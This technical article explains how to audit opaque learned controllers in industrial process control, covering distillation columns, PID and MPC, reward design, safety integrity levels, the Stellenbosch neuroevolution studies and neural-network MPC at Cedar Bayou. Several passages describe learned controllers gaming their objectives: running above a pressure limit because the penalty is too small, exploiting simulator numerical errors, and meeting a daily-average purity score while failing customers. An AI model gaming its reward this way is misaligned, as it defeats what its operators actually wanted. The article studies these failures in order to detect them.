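# Auditing opaque learned controllers in industrial process control

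## Learned controllers in process plants, and what an audit must establish

Process control keeps the temperatures, pressures, levels, flows and compositions in a plant near chosen values while feedstock, weather and demand change. Refineries, chemical works, mineral concentrators and power stations depend on it, and in most of them engineers wrote the rules that move the valves. A learned controller instead follows a rule produced by training, usually a neural network, which is a mathematical function with thousands of adjustable numbers called weights. Such a controller is opaque when a person can read every weight and still not know why it acts as it does. An audit checks, after training, what the controller does, why it works, where it fails and what catches a failure.

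### A distillation column and its controls

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. Steam boils the liquid at the base, vapour rises, and a condenser at the top turns it back into liquid. Part of that liquid, the reflux, runs back down the column, and the rest leaves as the top product, or distillate. The heavier component leaves at the bottom. Lecture notes from the University at Buffalo list the five quantities engineers most often control: the compositions of the two products, the liquid levels in the base and in the drum below the condenser, and the pressure.

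Each of these has a set point, the value the controller should hold it at. The controller does this by adjusting its manipulated variables. With the feed given, there are again five, according to the control engineer Skogestad in *Distillation control*: the reflux, the vapour boiled up from the base, the two product flows and the vapour leaving the top. Holding the two levels and the pressure uses three of them, which leaves two for controlling the purity of the products. Everything else that changes is a disturbance. The feed is the main one, and in most examples in the University of Edinburgh's *Module 3.1*, a course unit on column control, the controller is assumed to be unable to adjust the feed rate. Composition is slow to analyse, so controllers often use a temperature inside the column instead.

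The two remaining inputs, reflux and steam, each affect both products. More reflux purifies the top product but sends more light material towards the bottom, while more steam purifies the bottom product but sends more heavy material towards the top. This makes the column model in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control* (2020), a primer, ill-conditioned, which means that some combinations of reflux and steam change the products strongly and others hardly at all.

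Most plants handle such a column with one simple controller per loop. A PID controller computes its output from the error e, the gap between set point and measurement, as Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control*, write it out:

u(t) = Kp·e(t) + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

Suppose a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller is regulating a temperature that is two degrees below its set point. The proportional term opens the steam valve in proportion to this error. The integral term accumulates the error over time and keeps opening the valve until the error is gone. The derivative term responds to the speed of change and damps the approach. An engineer tunes three numbers, each with a known meaning. *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025) repeats an estimate that over 95% of process control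 loops use PID controllers.

Model predictive control (MPC) controls many variables together. At each step, an optimiser uses a mathematical model to predict how the process would respond to different sequences of moves, and picks the sequence that minimises its objective function within the limits. It sends only the first move to the plant, then repeats the calculation with fresh measurements. MPC typically sends set points to PID loops below it and receives its own targets from an economic optimiser above. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) describes this hierarchy and its weak point, the dependence on an accurate model. The gain over PID can be modest. *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design* (2025) compares PID, MPC and machine-learning controllers. An MPC that accounted for the actuator's limits did best in that comparison,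 but a PID controller with a correction for saturated valves also did well, with its three parameters and simple tuning.

### Reinforcement learning and the reward

Reinforcement learning replaces the engineer's rule with trial and error. The function that turns measurements into actions is the policy. In the teaching example of Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, the measurements are the temperature and concentration in a reactor, and the actions are changes to the coolant or the feed. At each step the policy chooses an action, the simulator computes what the reactor does next (including random disturbances), and a formula turns the result into a number, the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to increase the expected return, the sum of all later rewards:

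G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With one-minute steps and γ = 0.99, a reward an hour away keeps about 55% of its value and one eight hours away keeps less than 1%, so slow harm such as fouling would barely affect training.

Training happens in a simulator because the method needs far more experience than a plant can provide. Devarakonda and colleagues mention, as an extreme case, a game-playing agent that trained on roughly 45,000 years of play within ten months. Trial and error on a live column would also mean trying dangerous actions. But simulators can be wrong, and Bloor and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. The parameters may be uncertain within a correct set of equations, or the equations themselves may not describe the plant. Randomly varying the parameters during training prepares a policy only for the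 first kind.

The reward is where the engineer states what the controller is for. For a column it might read:

reward = value of products − cost of steam − β × (pressure above the limit)

where the last term is zero as long as the pressure stays within its limit. *Synthesis of separation processes with reinforcement learning* (2022), which concerns the design of columns rather than their operation, has a reward of this shape: revenue from both products, less annualised cost, less penalties. A product there earns revenue only at a purity of 95 mol%.

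Suppose that a higher pressure lets the condenser handle more vapour, that running 0.1 bar above the limit earns an extra €30 an hour, and that β is €200 per bar per hour. The penalty is only €20 an hour, so the policy with the highest return runs above the limit all day, and the training has worked exactly as specified. Bloor and colleagues note that good values of β are hard to find and that penalties do not guarantee compliance. They add that even the standard constrained form of reinforcement learning only caps the expected total of violations, whereas a plant usually needs its limits to hold at every step.

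*Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy that sets a valve between 0 (shut) and 1 (open) from two temperatures. The reward depends on a concentration that the policy never receives, and a weighting factor makes late errors count more than early ones. With the published setting, this factor is about 0.08 halfway through a run and 1 at the end. That suits a controller for steady operation, but it makes a high reward weak evidence of how well the policy performs in the first half of a transient.

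### Three places for a network

A neural network can enter this hierarchy at three points, and opacity is a different problem at each.

A learned network can serve as the model inside an optimiser. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, a survey by Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024), covers model predictive control of this type, with networks fitted to plant history or to a detailed simulation. Only the prediction is opaque, since the objective and the limits are still stated explicitly. An auditor can therefore test the network like any other model, by comparing its predictions with data. The key quantity to check is the process gain, which is how far, and in which direction, a measurement finally moves per unit of change in a manipulated variable. If the network has the wrong sign for the effect of steam on purity, the optimiser will move the steam valve the wrong way.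 The survey warns that data-driven models may not hold far outside their training conditions. A sign error can go unnoticed there.

The second possibility is that the network is the policy and sets the valves itself. Lawrence and colleagues rate its computing load during operation as negligible, against a high load for optimisation-based control, because the heavy computation is done during training. They also rate its handling of constraints as immature. This design is the most opaque. The reward shaped the weights but plays no part once the controller is running, so an observer has no stated objective to inspect and no prediction to compare with what happened next, and can see only the measurements going in and the valve positions coming out.

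In the third arrangement, the network supervises ordinary loops by tuning them or choosing their set points. Devarakonda and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment on a system of tanks in which the policy consisted of the PID parameters. It beat a commercial auto-tuner from Honeywell on performance and robustness, but needed 30 to 50 minutes of training, while the auto-tuner took about 10. However the network tunes a loop, the loop still follows the PID formula, and engineers can bound its three parameters. One design that Devarakonda and colleagues review returns to the baseline tuning unless the new values track the set point better. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) keeps part of the controller readable by starting from the operating recipes that engineers already use. It applies this method to a simulated polymerisation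 reactor on which conventional reinforcement learning struggled to find a suitable policy. The reason for each change of tuning or set point remains opaque. A sequence of changes can also destabilise a loop that would be stable under any one of the settings.

Most practitioners who have published a view favour this third arrangement. In *A practitioner's assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning for industrial process control applications*, a 2023 talk to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, Badgwell and Bartusiak required a control technology to be intelligent, consistent, flexible, nominally stable and free of offset (a lasting gap between measurement and set point). They found deficiencies in reinforcement learning and judged it "not likely to replace" PID or MPC, but saw uses for it in tuning controllers, advising operators during upsets and managing plant-wide disturbances such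 as weather.

In their 2025 survey, Bloor and colleagues take a similar position, expecting success from augmenting classical control rather than directly replacing it. They note that standard reinforcement learning does not by itself provide offset-free tracking or stability guarantees, both of which are on Badgwell and Bartusiak's list. They are more open to learned policies for processes that nobody can model well. However, they are academics who reviewed the literature and did not poll plant engineers, so their survey is not evidence that practitioners have changed their views since 2023. Lawrence and colleagues called tests on physical equipment "sparse" in 2024, with tank systems the most common subject, but some plants now run under learned control.

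### Layers of protection and safety integrity levels

No process plant relies on its controller alone. If the pump supplying cooling water to the condenser fails, vapour stops condensing and the pressure rises. The control system first opens the cooling valve fully, which has no effect. An alarm then sounds, and an operator has a few minutes to cut the steam. If the pressure reaches a higher threshold, the safety instrumented system shuts the steam off through its own sensor, logic and valve, whatever the controller is doing. If the pressure still keeps rising, a relief valve opens mechanically and vents the column to a safe place.

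Safety layers provide their full combined protection only if they fail independently. *Artificial Intelligence in Process Control*, Neve's opinion piece for chemical engineers, cites the Texas City refinery explosion of March 2005, in which a distillation tower overfilled and 15 workers died, and notes that the level indicators did not match the tower's contents. A learned controller relying on those indicators would have received the same false level. A network with frozen weights can return the same action for the same measurements every time, so Neve's objection that modern AI is probabilistic, while shutdowns and PID loops demand certainty, does not apply to many learned controllers. The harder problem is that an engineer cannot predict what action such a controller will take.

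Engineers grade the reliability of a safety function by its safety integrity level (SIL). The international standards IEC 61508 and, for the process industries, IEC 61511 define four levels. For a function needed no more than about once a year, the level is based on the average probability that the function fails when needed.

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
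| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to one complete safety function, such as shutting off the steam at high pressure, including its sensor, logic and valve. It is not a rating of a controller's quality. Assessors separately limit how much risk reduction a plant may claim for its control system.

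The controller still affects the accident rate, which is the rate of demands multiplied by the probability of failure on demand. If a trip fails once in 100 demands and the plant needs it once in ten years, the expected rate is one accident in 1,000 years. If a learned controller then saves steam by running closer to the limit, and the demand comes once a year, the expected rate rises to one accident in 100 years, even though the safety system is unchanged.

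### The four questions of an audit

An audit of a learned controller has four questions to answer, and a good answer to one is no substitute for the others.

An audit must establish how the controller acts across the conditions that can occur in the plant, including start-up, faulty sensors and unusual feeds as well as the normal operating point.

An audit must establish why a controller works, because a record of good actions may not reveal what the controller relies on. Suppose that in the simulator the temperature of the feed always rises with its content of light material, and the policy has come to rely on that temperature. It will perform well in every simulated test. If the plant then installs a new heat exchanger upstream, the link between temperature and content disappears, and the controller begins to make the wrong moves.

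An audit must establish whether and where the controller fails, either by identifying specific combinations of state and disturbance that lead to a broken limit or by arguing that none exist within a stated range.

For each failure found, the auditor has to name the protection layer that responds, show that it responds in time, and show that it is not affected by the fault that caused the failure.

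The whole controller is available as a file of numbers, but a single weight in that file has no meaning of its own, unlike Kp in a PID loop, which gives the size of the valve's response to each degree of error. A small policy with six measurements, two hidden layers of 64 units and two valves to set has 4,738 adjustable numbers. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and, in a common design, outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Swapping two units in a layer, together with their connections, leaves every action of the controller the same. So does doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights.

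A learned controller's weights determine its action for any set of measurements, and a computer can calculate that action in an instant. But six measurements with ten levels each make a million sets, and reading the weights does not reveal the pattern of actions across them. The weights also don't record which feature of the simulator caused an action to earn reward. Failure depends on the plant as much as on the controller, so the same weights can be safe on a clean column and unsafe on a fouled one. The information about what would catch a failure is in the trip's test records and the relief valve's sizing calculation.

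## Simulation studies in which controllers found unexpected strategies

Between 2000 and 2010, Alex Conradie, Chris Aldrich and colleagues at Stellenbosch University in South Africa trained neural networks to control simulated reactors, grinding mills and a complete chemical plant, as well as one real distillation pilot plant. They gave the training algorithm an economic goal and left it to find the operating point, which measurements to use for controlling each valve, and how to move the valves. Some of the controllers achieved high returns in regions that engineers usually avoid. An auditor has to determine whether such a result comes from the process, the simulator or the reward.

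### How SANE and SMNE build a controller

Most reinforcement learning algorithms adjust one policy a little at a time, whereas an evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, tries them in the simulator and breeds new ones from the best. The early Stellenbosch work used SANE (Symbiotic, Adaptive Neuro-Evolution). *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Symbiotic Evolution*, by Moriarty and Miikkulainen, had introduced SANE and tested it on balancing a pole, where it formed effective networks 9 to 16 times faster than one established method and twice as fast as two others.

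The members of SANE's population are single neurons, the hidden units of a network. Each neuron carries a list of connections, and each entry on the list names a measurement or a valve and gives a weight. One generation runs as follows:

1. The algorithm clears the score of every neuron.
2. It draws a set of neurons at random and joins them into a network.
3. The network controls the simulated process for a while, and the simulator adds up the return, for example the value of the product less the cost of feed and energy.
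4. The algorithm credits this return to every neuron in the network.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until each neuron has served in several networks, then divides each neuron's total by the number of networks it served in.
6. The neurons with the best averages exchange parts of their connection lists to produce offspring, which replace the worst neurons, and a few weights change at random.

Suppose the average network earns €380 an hour and the networks containing a particular neuron average €410. That neuron will have offspring, although nobody knows what it contributed. The procedure is not specific to process plants, and Chessprogramming wiki's *David E. Moriarty* lists the board games Othello and Go among the procedure's other uses.

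An evolutionary search over individual neurons has to keep several complementary kinds, because no neuron can control a process alone. *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (2011), a survey written in the late 1990s, gives this as the reason such populations stay diverse and adapt quickly when the environment changes. Early convergence on one good solution leaves few alternatives to test.

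Conradie, Miikkulainen and Aldrich (2002), in *Intelligent process control utilising symbiotic memetic neuro-evolution*, presented a successor, SMNE. It keeps the evolutionary search and adds two things. Implicit fitness sharing makes similar candidates divide the credit for doing the same job, which leaves room for unusual ones. Particle swarm optimisation then refines promising candidates locally. In its common form, each candidate is a list of weights x that moves with a velocity v, and every round updates both:

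v ← w·v + c₁r₁(p − x) + c₂r₂(g − x), then x ← x + v

Here p is the best position this candidate has found, g is the best position any candidate in the swarm has found, r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and w, c₁ and c₂ are constants. The evolutionary part finds a promising region, and the swarm searches within it. The combination learned faster in a test on a simulated bioreactor.

Neither method needs an engineer to decide beforehand which measurement will control which valve. In conventional design, engineers make this decision, called pairing, early. Five measurements and five valves allow 120 one-to-one pairings, and twelve of each allow about 479 million. Engineers narrow these down using rules of thumb and arrangements that worked before. Conradie (2004), in *A neurocontrol paradigm for intelligent process control using evolutionary reinforcement learning*, criticises this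 approach as largely heuristic. In SANE, the connections evolve along with the weights. More generally, if a network can use every measurement and act on every valve, a weight near zero effectively removes a link. Links therefore survive when the networks that contain them earn more.

Conradie considers it an advantage that the method requires minimal engineering judgement, but it also leaves the auditor without the kind of drawing that shows which measurement moves which valve in a PID scheme. In an evolved network, every measurement may affect every valve, by an amount that depends on the state of the plant. The auditor has to find these links by experiment, for instance with attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to an action.

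### Reactors run at their economic optimum

*Neurocontroller development for nonlinear processes utilising evolutionary reinforcement learning* (Conradie, 2000) used SANE to train controllers for four simulated reactor arrangements, all strongly nonlinear, so the effect of a valve changes greatly from one operating point to another. Errors in the model parameters degraded the networks' performance much less than that of the implementations of model predictive control used for comparison, and the networks needed no added correction to remove offset. Later reviewers found reinforcement learning weak on this point, but they were asking for a guarantee, while the thesis reports a result for particular reactors and particular errors.

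More unusually, Conradie and Aldrich (2005), in *Development of neurocontrollers with evolutionary reinforcement learning*, let the algorithm choose the operating point. Engineers normally fix the steady state first, with a margin, and then design the controller. If the most profitable region is hard to control, they build a larger vessel and avoid that region. Conradie and Aldrich call this overdesign and tried to avoid it in a simulated bioreactor, a vessel in which living cells turn a nutrient into product. SANE found the most profitable steady state and developed the controller for it in a single step. Conradie and Aldrich report that the controller remained robust under significant process uncertainty.

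A textbook fermenter (a simpler case than theirs) shows why the profitable point may lie in an awkward place. Nutrient flows in at a rate D, measured in vessel volumes per hour, and cells flow out at the same rate. The cells grow at the rate

μ = μmax·S / (K + S)

where S is the concentration of nutrient left in the vessel. At steady state growth must equal outflow, so μ = D. With μmax = 0.5 per hour, K = 0.1 g/L and 10 g/L of nutrient in the feed, the vessel produces the most cells per hour at D = 0.45. Above D = 0.495 the cells leave faster than they can grow and the culture washes out. The optimum therefore lies only 10% below a total loss of production. An engineer who runs at D = 0.35 for safety gives up about a sixth of the output.

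A controller that maximises return in such a vessel will operate at the edge of the allowed range. An auditor needs to know how large a disturbance it can absorb there. Its policy may also place more demands on the protection system than a cautious one would.

*Nonlinear, Adaptive Process Control*, the Neural Networks Research Group's summary of work from 2001 and 2002, describes a related project in which a bioreactor controller learned off-line and then kept adapting to process changes during operation, while avoiding hard operating limits. Conradie calls the technique adaptive neural swarming and uses it to follow a drifting economic optimum. Because the weights keep changing, an audit of the original weights does not cover such a controller a month later. The auditor would have to examine both the rule that changes the weights and the limits on how far they can move, or repeat the audit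 after every change.

### Grinding mills and a complete plant

A ball mill is a rotating drum in which steel balls crush ore. Water carries the ground ore to a sump, and a pump sends it to a cyclone, which separates fine particles from coarse ones and returns the coarse ones to the mill. Adding water to the sump raises its level and also thins the slurry, which changes the size of the particles leaving the circuit and the load returning to the mill. Separate control loops on such a circuit therefore disturb one another. Engineers usually slow some of the loops or add a decoupler, an explicit calculation that cancels the known side effects of each control action.

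Conradie and Aldrich (2001), in *Neurocontrol of a ball mill grinding circuit using evolutionary reinforcement learning*, trained one network on a simulation of the entire circuit and report that SANE learned implicitly to eliminate the interactions between control loops. The network thus did the work of a decoupler, but an engineer could not identify any part of it as one. Operators often switch a single valve to manual control, for instance when it sticks. If the loops are separate, operators know roughly what the remaining ones will do, but a single coordinated network may keep adjusting the other valves to compensate for moves that the stuck valve no longer makes. An audit should therefore repeat the simulation with each valve frozen in turn.

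De Groenewald, Aldrich and colleagues (2007), in *Simulated neurocontrol of an autogenous mill with evolutionary reinforcement learning*, applied SANE to a mill in which the ore grinds itself. Their simulator was a neural network fitted to plant data, and it covered only part of the possible states. They still judged the simulated results satisfactory. Plant data mostly record how operators already run the mill, so the simulator has to extrapolate when a policy operates the mill differently. A second run in the same simulator will repeat the extrapolation and confirm the result.

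The largest simulation was the Tennessee Eastman problem, a model of a chemical plant that the Eastman company published as a challenge for control researchers. It joins a reactor, condenser, separator, compressor and stripping column through a recycle stream, and has 41 measurements and 12 manipulated variables. Conradie used SMNE to develop a controller for the plant without first dividing it into units, as conventional plant-wide design usually does. Across all the simulations in the thesis, he reports high economic performance in highly nonlinear regions and significant generalisation under process uncertainty.

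These results show how well the controllers performed. For the simulated conditions, they help answer the first question of an audit, how the controller acts. High returns and robustness do not identify which property of the process a network exploited, and a network that exploited an error in the equations could achieve both.

### The distillation pilot plant

The Stellenbosch group also built a batch distillation plant with several interacting columns, with mixed results. In Conradie's 2000 thesis, training SANE directly on the plant had limited success, and the policies generalised poorly. Conradie suspected that the search had covered too small a region of states and that sensor noise had disturbed the scoring. Noise is a particular danger for an evolutionary method because a neuron that was present during a few lucky readings gets credit for them. Conradie suggested training on an approximate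 model first.

In *Neurocontrol of a multi-effect batch distillation pilot plant*, Conradie and Aldrich (2010) built a model of the plant from recorded measurements using singular spectrum analysis. This method lines up a time series with delayed copies of itself in a large table, splits the table into independent patterns and keeps the few that account for most of the variation. These patterns serve as the state of the process, and the model is trained to predict how they change. Conradie and Aldrich then trained a neural network on this model using symbiotic memetic neuro-evolution (SMNE) and used the network to control the plant.

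Batch time and energy consumption both fell by 45% compared with conventional control. Since energy fell by the same share as time, the average heat input per hour cannot have risen, so the controller did not shorten batches simply by applying more heat.

The comparison has a weakness, though. The conventional system consisted of proportional-integral loops (PID without the derivative term), which the researchers set up without modelling or significant tuning. They did this to compare two methods that required about the same time and money. The comparison is fair on that basis, but it does not show how much of the 45% well-tuned loops would also have saved. The run on real equipment is still valuable evidence for an audit because simulator error cannot explain its results, but it covers only the conditions of those batches.

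### A learned policy that agreed with the recipe

Other simulation studies have produced no surprise at all, and one of them is instructive for that reason. Zhu, Rendall and colleagues, in *Control of A Polyol Process Using Reinforcement Learning*, a joint study by Louisiana State University and the chemical company Dow in the proceedings of the ADCHEM 2021 conference, trained a policy on a simulation of an industrial batch reactor. The reactor makes polyols, long-chain alcohols used in foams, from ethylene oxide and propylene oxide. The policy received 13 measurements and set three quantities, the two oxide flows and the temperature. A batch was complete when four parameters reached their targets: the unreacted oxide, two measures of quality and a safety parameter. The reward at time step t was

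r = c/t if all four parameters are on target, and otherwise r = −(d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄)

where c is a positive constant and each d is the distance of one parameter from its target. Finishing at step 82 instead of step 100 raises the final payment by about 22%.

After about 4,700 simulated batches, the policy had settled on flows of both oxides that nearly matched the plant's historical operation and a recipe that earlier researchers had computed by conventional optimisation. Only the temperature differed, slightly, at the start. Zhu and colleagues then raised the upper bounds on all three manipulated variables and trained again. The new policy fed the oxides faster, with pauses for the reactor to consume them, and the batch reached its targets in 18% less time.

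The agreement under the old bounds is good evidence that the training worked, but weaker evidence that the simulator is accurate, because the computed recipe comes from the same published work as the reactor model and would share its errors. The historical operation is independent evidence, but it lies inside the old bounds. Neither covers the region where the 18% was found, so the only remaining support is Zhu and colleagues' judgement that faster feeding agrees with prior knowledge of the process.

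There are also safety reasons to examine that region closely. Unreacted oxide can still react and release heat if cooling fails. Faster feeding can increase the amount of unreacted oxide, and the pauses reduce it again. The reward adds the safety parameter's distance to the other three, so during the batch a policy can accept a worse value of that parameter to improve another. Anyone widening the bounds on a real reactor would first need to know why they were set where they are, and whether the cooling system could handle the largest amount of oxide present at any point in the new schedule.

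### Three explanations and how to test them

Some odd actions are arbitrary rather than strategic. *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* points out that random changes accumulate in any part of a policy that hardly affects the score, so the actions for rarely visited states drift towards arbitrary values. Networks trained by other methods can also lose what they learned about rare states, because updates from common states overwrite it. An auditor can check whether an odd action is strategic by replacing it with the conventional one and rerunning the simulation with fresh random disturbances. If the return stays the same, the action is not part of a strategy. It may still be dangerous, and falsification, a directed search for failures, is the method for finding dangerous actions.

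If the return does fall, the surprising action matters, and there are three things it may be exploiting.

A learned controller may exploit real behaviour that engineers had not used. In a robotics example from one survey, a robot had to herd another into a pasture. The second robot moved at random but avoided obstacles, and the first learned to steer it by using this avoidance. After 250 generations it succeeded in 86% of attempts, compared with 27% for hand-written rules. A strategy based on real behaviour should still work in a different simulator, so auditors can test it by running the policy in an independent model. That model must not share the data or assumptions the strategy depends on, because two programs that take their vapour pressures from the same databank will reproduce the same errors.

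A controller trained in simulation may exploit an error in the simulator. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects cases of this from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms. In one, Robert Feldt evolved control programs for a system that brakes aircraft as they land. The score favoured low forces on the aircraft, and some programs soon reached nearly perfect scores. They braked violently enough to break up a real aircraft, but the value for the force was too large for the computer to store, so it registered as zero. Process simulators have similar weak points, such as time steps that are too long for a sudden move, or formulas fitted to data from a narrower range of conditions than the controller can reach.

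Conservation laws give a cheap test for many of these errors. For each chemical component, over any period,

amount fed + amount formed by reaction − amount removed − increase in the amount held = 0

and a similar sum holds for energy. If a policy's gain comes with matter or heat from nowhere, the gain is false. A simulator can close both balances and still be wrong, for example about how fast a reaction runs. The test also has a blind spot that affects the Stellenbosch work. A model fitted to measurements, like the one for the distillation pilot plant, describes statistical patterns and not kilograms, so there may be no balance to check.

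When balance checks can't show whether a gain is real, an auditor can rerun the policy with the reaction rate, heat transfer and feed composition each shifted within its plausible range. A gain that shrinks gradually as a parameter moves is more credible than one that vanishes when a parameter changes by 1%. But if the simulator leaves out fouling, only an independent model or the plant can show its effect.

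The third possibility is a flaw in the reward. Lehman and colleagues also describe simulated creatures that were supposed to evolve to move fast. Some grew tall and fell over, which briefly produced a high speed. The physics was right, but the score measured the wrong thing. An independent simulator would have confirmed the result, so the way to test for a reward flaw is to change the suspect term and train again. For the column that ran above its pressure limit because the added reward exceeded the penalty, doubling the penalty would turn the gain into a loss, and a newly trained policy should then stay below the limit. Retraining shows how much of the gain depended on breaking the limit, whereas rescoring the old policy shows only that it breaks it.

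### An invented case

The following column and all its numbers are invented. Under conventional control, the column uses 10 tonnes of steam an hour. A learned policy, tested in the simulator it was trained in, meets the purity requirement with 8.2 tonnes, a saving of 18%. Oddly, the policy lowers the column's pressure every night and cuts the steam sharply for two minutes every twenty minutes.

The auditor first replaces the steam pulses with a steady flow. The column then needs 0.6 tonnes an hour more steam to reach the same purity, so the pulses matter. The auditor next checks the balance for the lighter component. Over 24 hours, 960 kmol enters in the feed and 972 kmol leaves in the products, although the column holds as much at the end as at the start. The auditor traces the extra 12 kmol to the simulator's time step of one minute. During a pulse, the calculated amount of liquid on some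 trays falls below zero, and the program resets it to zero, which adds material. With a time step of one second, the balance closes and the pulses save no steam.

The remaining strategy is to lower the pressure at night. A second model, with vapour data from a different laboratory, also shows a saving, though a smaller one. Many mixtures separate more easily at low pressure, and colder water at night lets the condenser hold a lower pressure than it could by day. (A learned controller for data-centre cooling at Google made similar use of winter weather.) The auditor then varies the feed rate, the fouling of the condenser and the vapour data over 200 runs. The strategy saves steam in all but 14 of them. In those 14, the feed rate is high and the column floods because vapour takes up more room at low pressure, moves faster and carries liquid upwards. The strategy is real, but it needs a lower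 limit on pressure that depends on the feed rate.

Last, the auditor looks at the reward, which scored purity as a daily average. The policy had let purity drop before dawn and made up for it in the afternoon, which does not help a customer who loads a tanker at six in the morning. A policy retrained with the new pressure limit and a purity requirement that applies every minute saves 0.7 tonnes an hour in the second model.

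| Stage of the audit | Steam saved, tonnes per hour |
|---|---|
| Original policy in its training simulator | 1.8 |
| Time step corrected, balance closed | 1.2 |
| Second model | 0.9 |
| New policy with stricter purity rule and pressure limit | 0.7 |

Doing the balance before the new training saved work, because the balance took an afternoon and the training took weeks. The auditor can also test the resulting explanation on the plant. On a cold night with a moderate feed rate, an operator can lower the pressure by a small step and adjust the steam until the purity returns to its previous level. If the explanation is right, the column will need less steam, by about the amount the second model predicts for that step.

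## What plants reported about neural-network control in the 1990s and early 2000s

Refineries, polymer plants and power stations were using neural networks in their control systems while the Stellenbosch group was still working mostly in simulation. Engineers trained these networks on plant records, not by reinforcement learning, and in the best-documented products used them only as the model inside an optimiser. The networks ran on real equipment for years, and some of the companies involved published what happened, though most of these reports come from firms that sold the software.

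Hussain (1999), in *Review of the applications of neural networks in chemical process control*, lists sensor data analysis, fault detection and process identification as the established uses of neural networks, and describes the interest in using them for control as recent.

### A network as the model inside MPC

Pavilion Technologies, a software company, sold one of the leading neural-network control products. *Neural Network Based Model Predictive Control* (Piche, Keeler and colleagues, 1999), written entirely by Pavilion employees, reports more than 50 industrial applications of the company's controller, compared with over 2,000 for model predictive control (MPC) of every kind. According to the paper, a survey co-written by Badgwell ranked it the most widely used nonlinear MPC controller in the process industries.

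Ordinary MPC uses a linear model, in which a valve has the same process gain at every operating point. That is good enough for a plant that stays at one, but a polymer reactor makes one grade of plastic for a few days and then changes to another, and the gain at the new grade can be ten times larger or smaller.

A nonlinear model needs data from every grade, but the available data have gaps. In a plant test, engineers step one input at a time and record the response, which shows how fast the process reacts, but few plants will accept such tests in more than one operating region. The historical records cover every grade, but the existing controllers were moving the valves in response to the measurements throughout, so the speed of response is hard to extract. Pavilion therefore used the historical records for the steady states and the plant test for the dynamics.

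The neural network N gives the value at which the output finally settles for a constant input u:

y_final = N(u)

A linear equation describes how the output gets there:

y(t) = −a₁·y(t−1) − a₂·y(t−2) + b₁·u(t−d−1) + b₂·u(t−d−2)

where d is a delay. Once everything has settled, this equation has the gain (b₁ + b₂)/(1 + a₁ + a₂). The controller takes the slope of the network at the current operating point and rescales b₁ and b₂ until the linear equation has the same gain. The coefficients a₁ and a₂ stay as they were, so the network changes how far the output moves but leaves the basic shape of the response alone.

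With this rescaling, called gain scheduling, the gain at the start of a grade change may be wrong by the end. Suppose the gain falls steadily from 2.0 to 0.5 as an input rises by 4 units. The output then rises by 5, but a model that keeps the initial gain predicts a rise of 8. To correct this, Piche and colleagues calculate the final input as soon as the set point changes, read the network's gain at both the initial and final inputs, and interpolate linearly between the two gains.

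Users can also put upper and lower bounds on both gains. With tight bounds, the controller behaves almost like the linear MPC that engineers already knew, and they can loosen the bounds as they gain confidence. Piche and colleagues say this control over the amount of nonlinearity was important for acceptance in many applications. The optimiser also keeps each input and its rate of change within set limits.

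### The polyethylene reactor at Cedar Bayou

The reported applications include wood-pulp digesters, milk evaporators and dryers, polypropylene reactors and a catalytic cracking unit in a refinery. Only one has published results, a polyethylene reactor at Chevron's plant in Cedar Bayou, Texas, which made about 230,000 tons a year. The controller had seven inputs and five outputs, and some of the gains varied by a factor of ten or more. Every grade change produced several hours of polymer that the plant could not sell as prime product.

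With the controller in place, the average transition time fell by half, and so did the variance of the melt index, the main measure of quality, which describes how easily the molten plastic flows. Unscheduled shutdowns stopped. The controller had been running for two years, and operators accepted it well.

Halving the variance reduces the typical deviation by about 29%, which is still a solid improvement. The shutdowns matter most to a safety audit, but the evidence on them is thin because Piche and colleagues do not give the earlier rate. If the reactor had previously tripped once a year on average, two years without a trip would occur by chance about one time in seven. The results first appeared in a conference paper with three authors, two of whom also co-wrote the Pavilion paper.

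The reactor is also an odd example of the method, which combines historical data with plant tests because dynamics are hard to extract from such data. No one ran step tests there, and the engineers derived the dynamics from the historical data and their knowledge of the process. Two years of good operation suggest that the dynamics were accurate enough at Cedar Bayou, but they are weak evidence for skipping the tests at another plant.

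### Gain inversion

An optimiser that uses a model needs each of the model's gains to have the right sign. Suppose that opening a valve by one unit eventually raises the output by 0.5, a true gain of +0.5, but the fitted network's gain in this region is −0.2. If the output is 2 units too low, the optimiser in the simplest case divides the required change by the model's gain and moves the valve by 2/(−0.2) = −10 units. The output then falls by 5, and the error grows from 2 to 7.

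| Round | Error before the move | Valve move | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −10 | −5 |
| 2 | 7 | −35 | −17.5 |
| 3 | 24.5 | −122.5 | −61.25 |

The valve soon reaches a limit and stays there, with the output far below its set point. This is gain inversion. In general, if g is the true gain and m the model's gain, each round multiplies the error by

1 − g/m

which is 3.5 in the example. The error shrinks only if g/m lies between 0 and 2. A model gain of 1.0, twice the true value, is harmless, since the error halves each time. A model gain of 0.2 has the right sign but is less than half the true value, and the output then swings past its set point by more in every round.

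Feedback in MPC does not correct the wrong gain. After each move, the controller subtracts its prediction from the measurement and carries the difference forward as a disturbance. In the first round it predicts a rise of 2 but measures a fall of 5, so it records a disturbance of −7 and uses the same wrong gain to calculate a larger move to cancel it.

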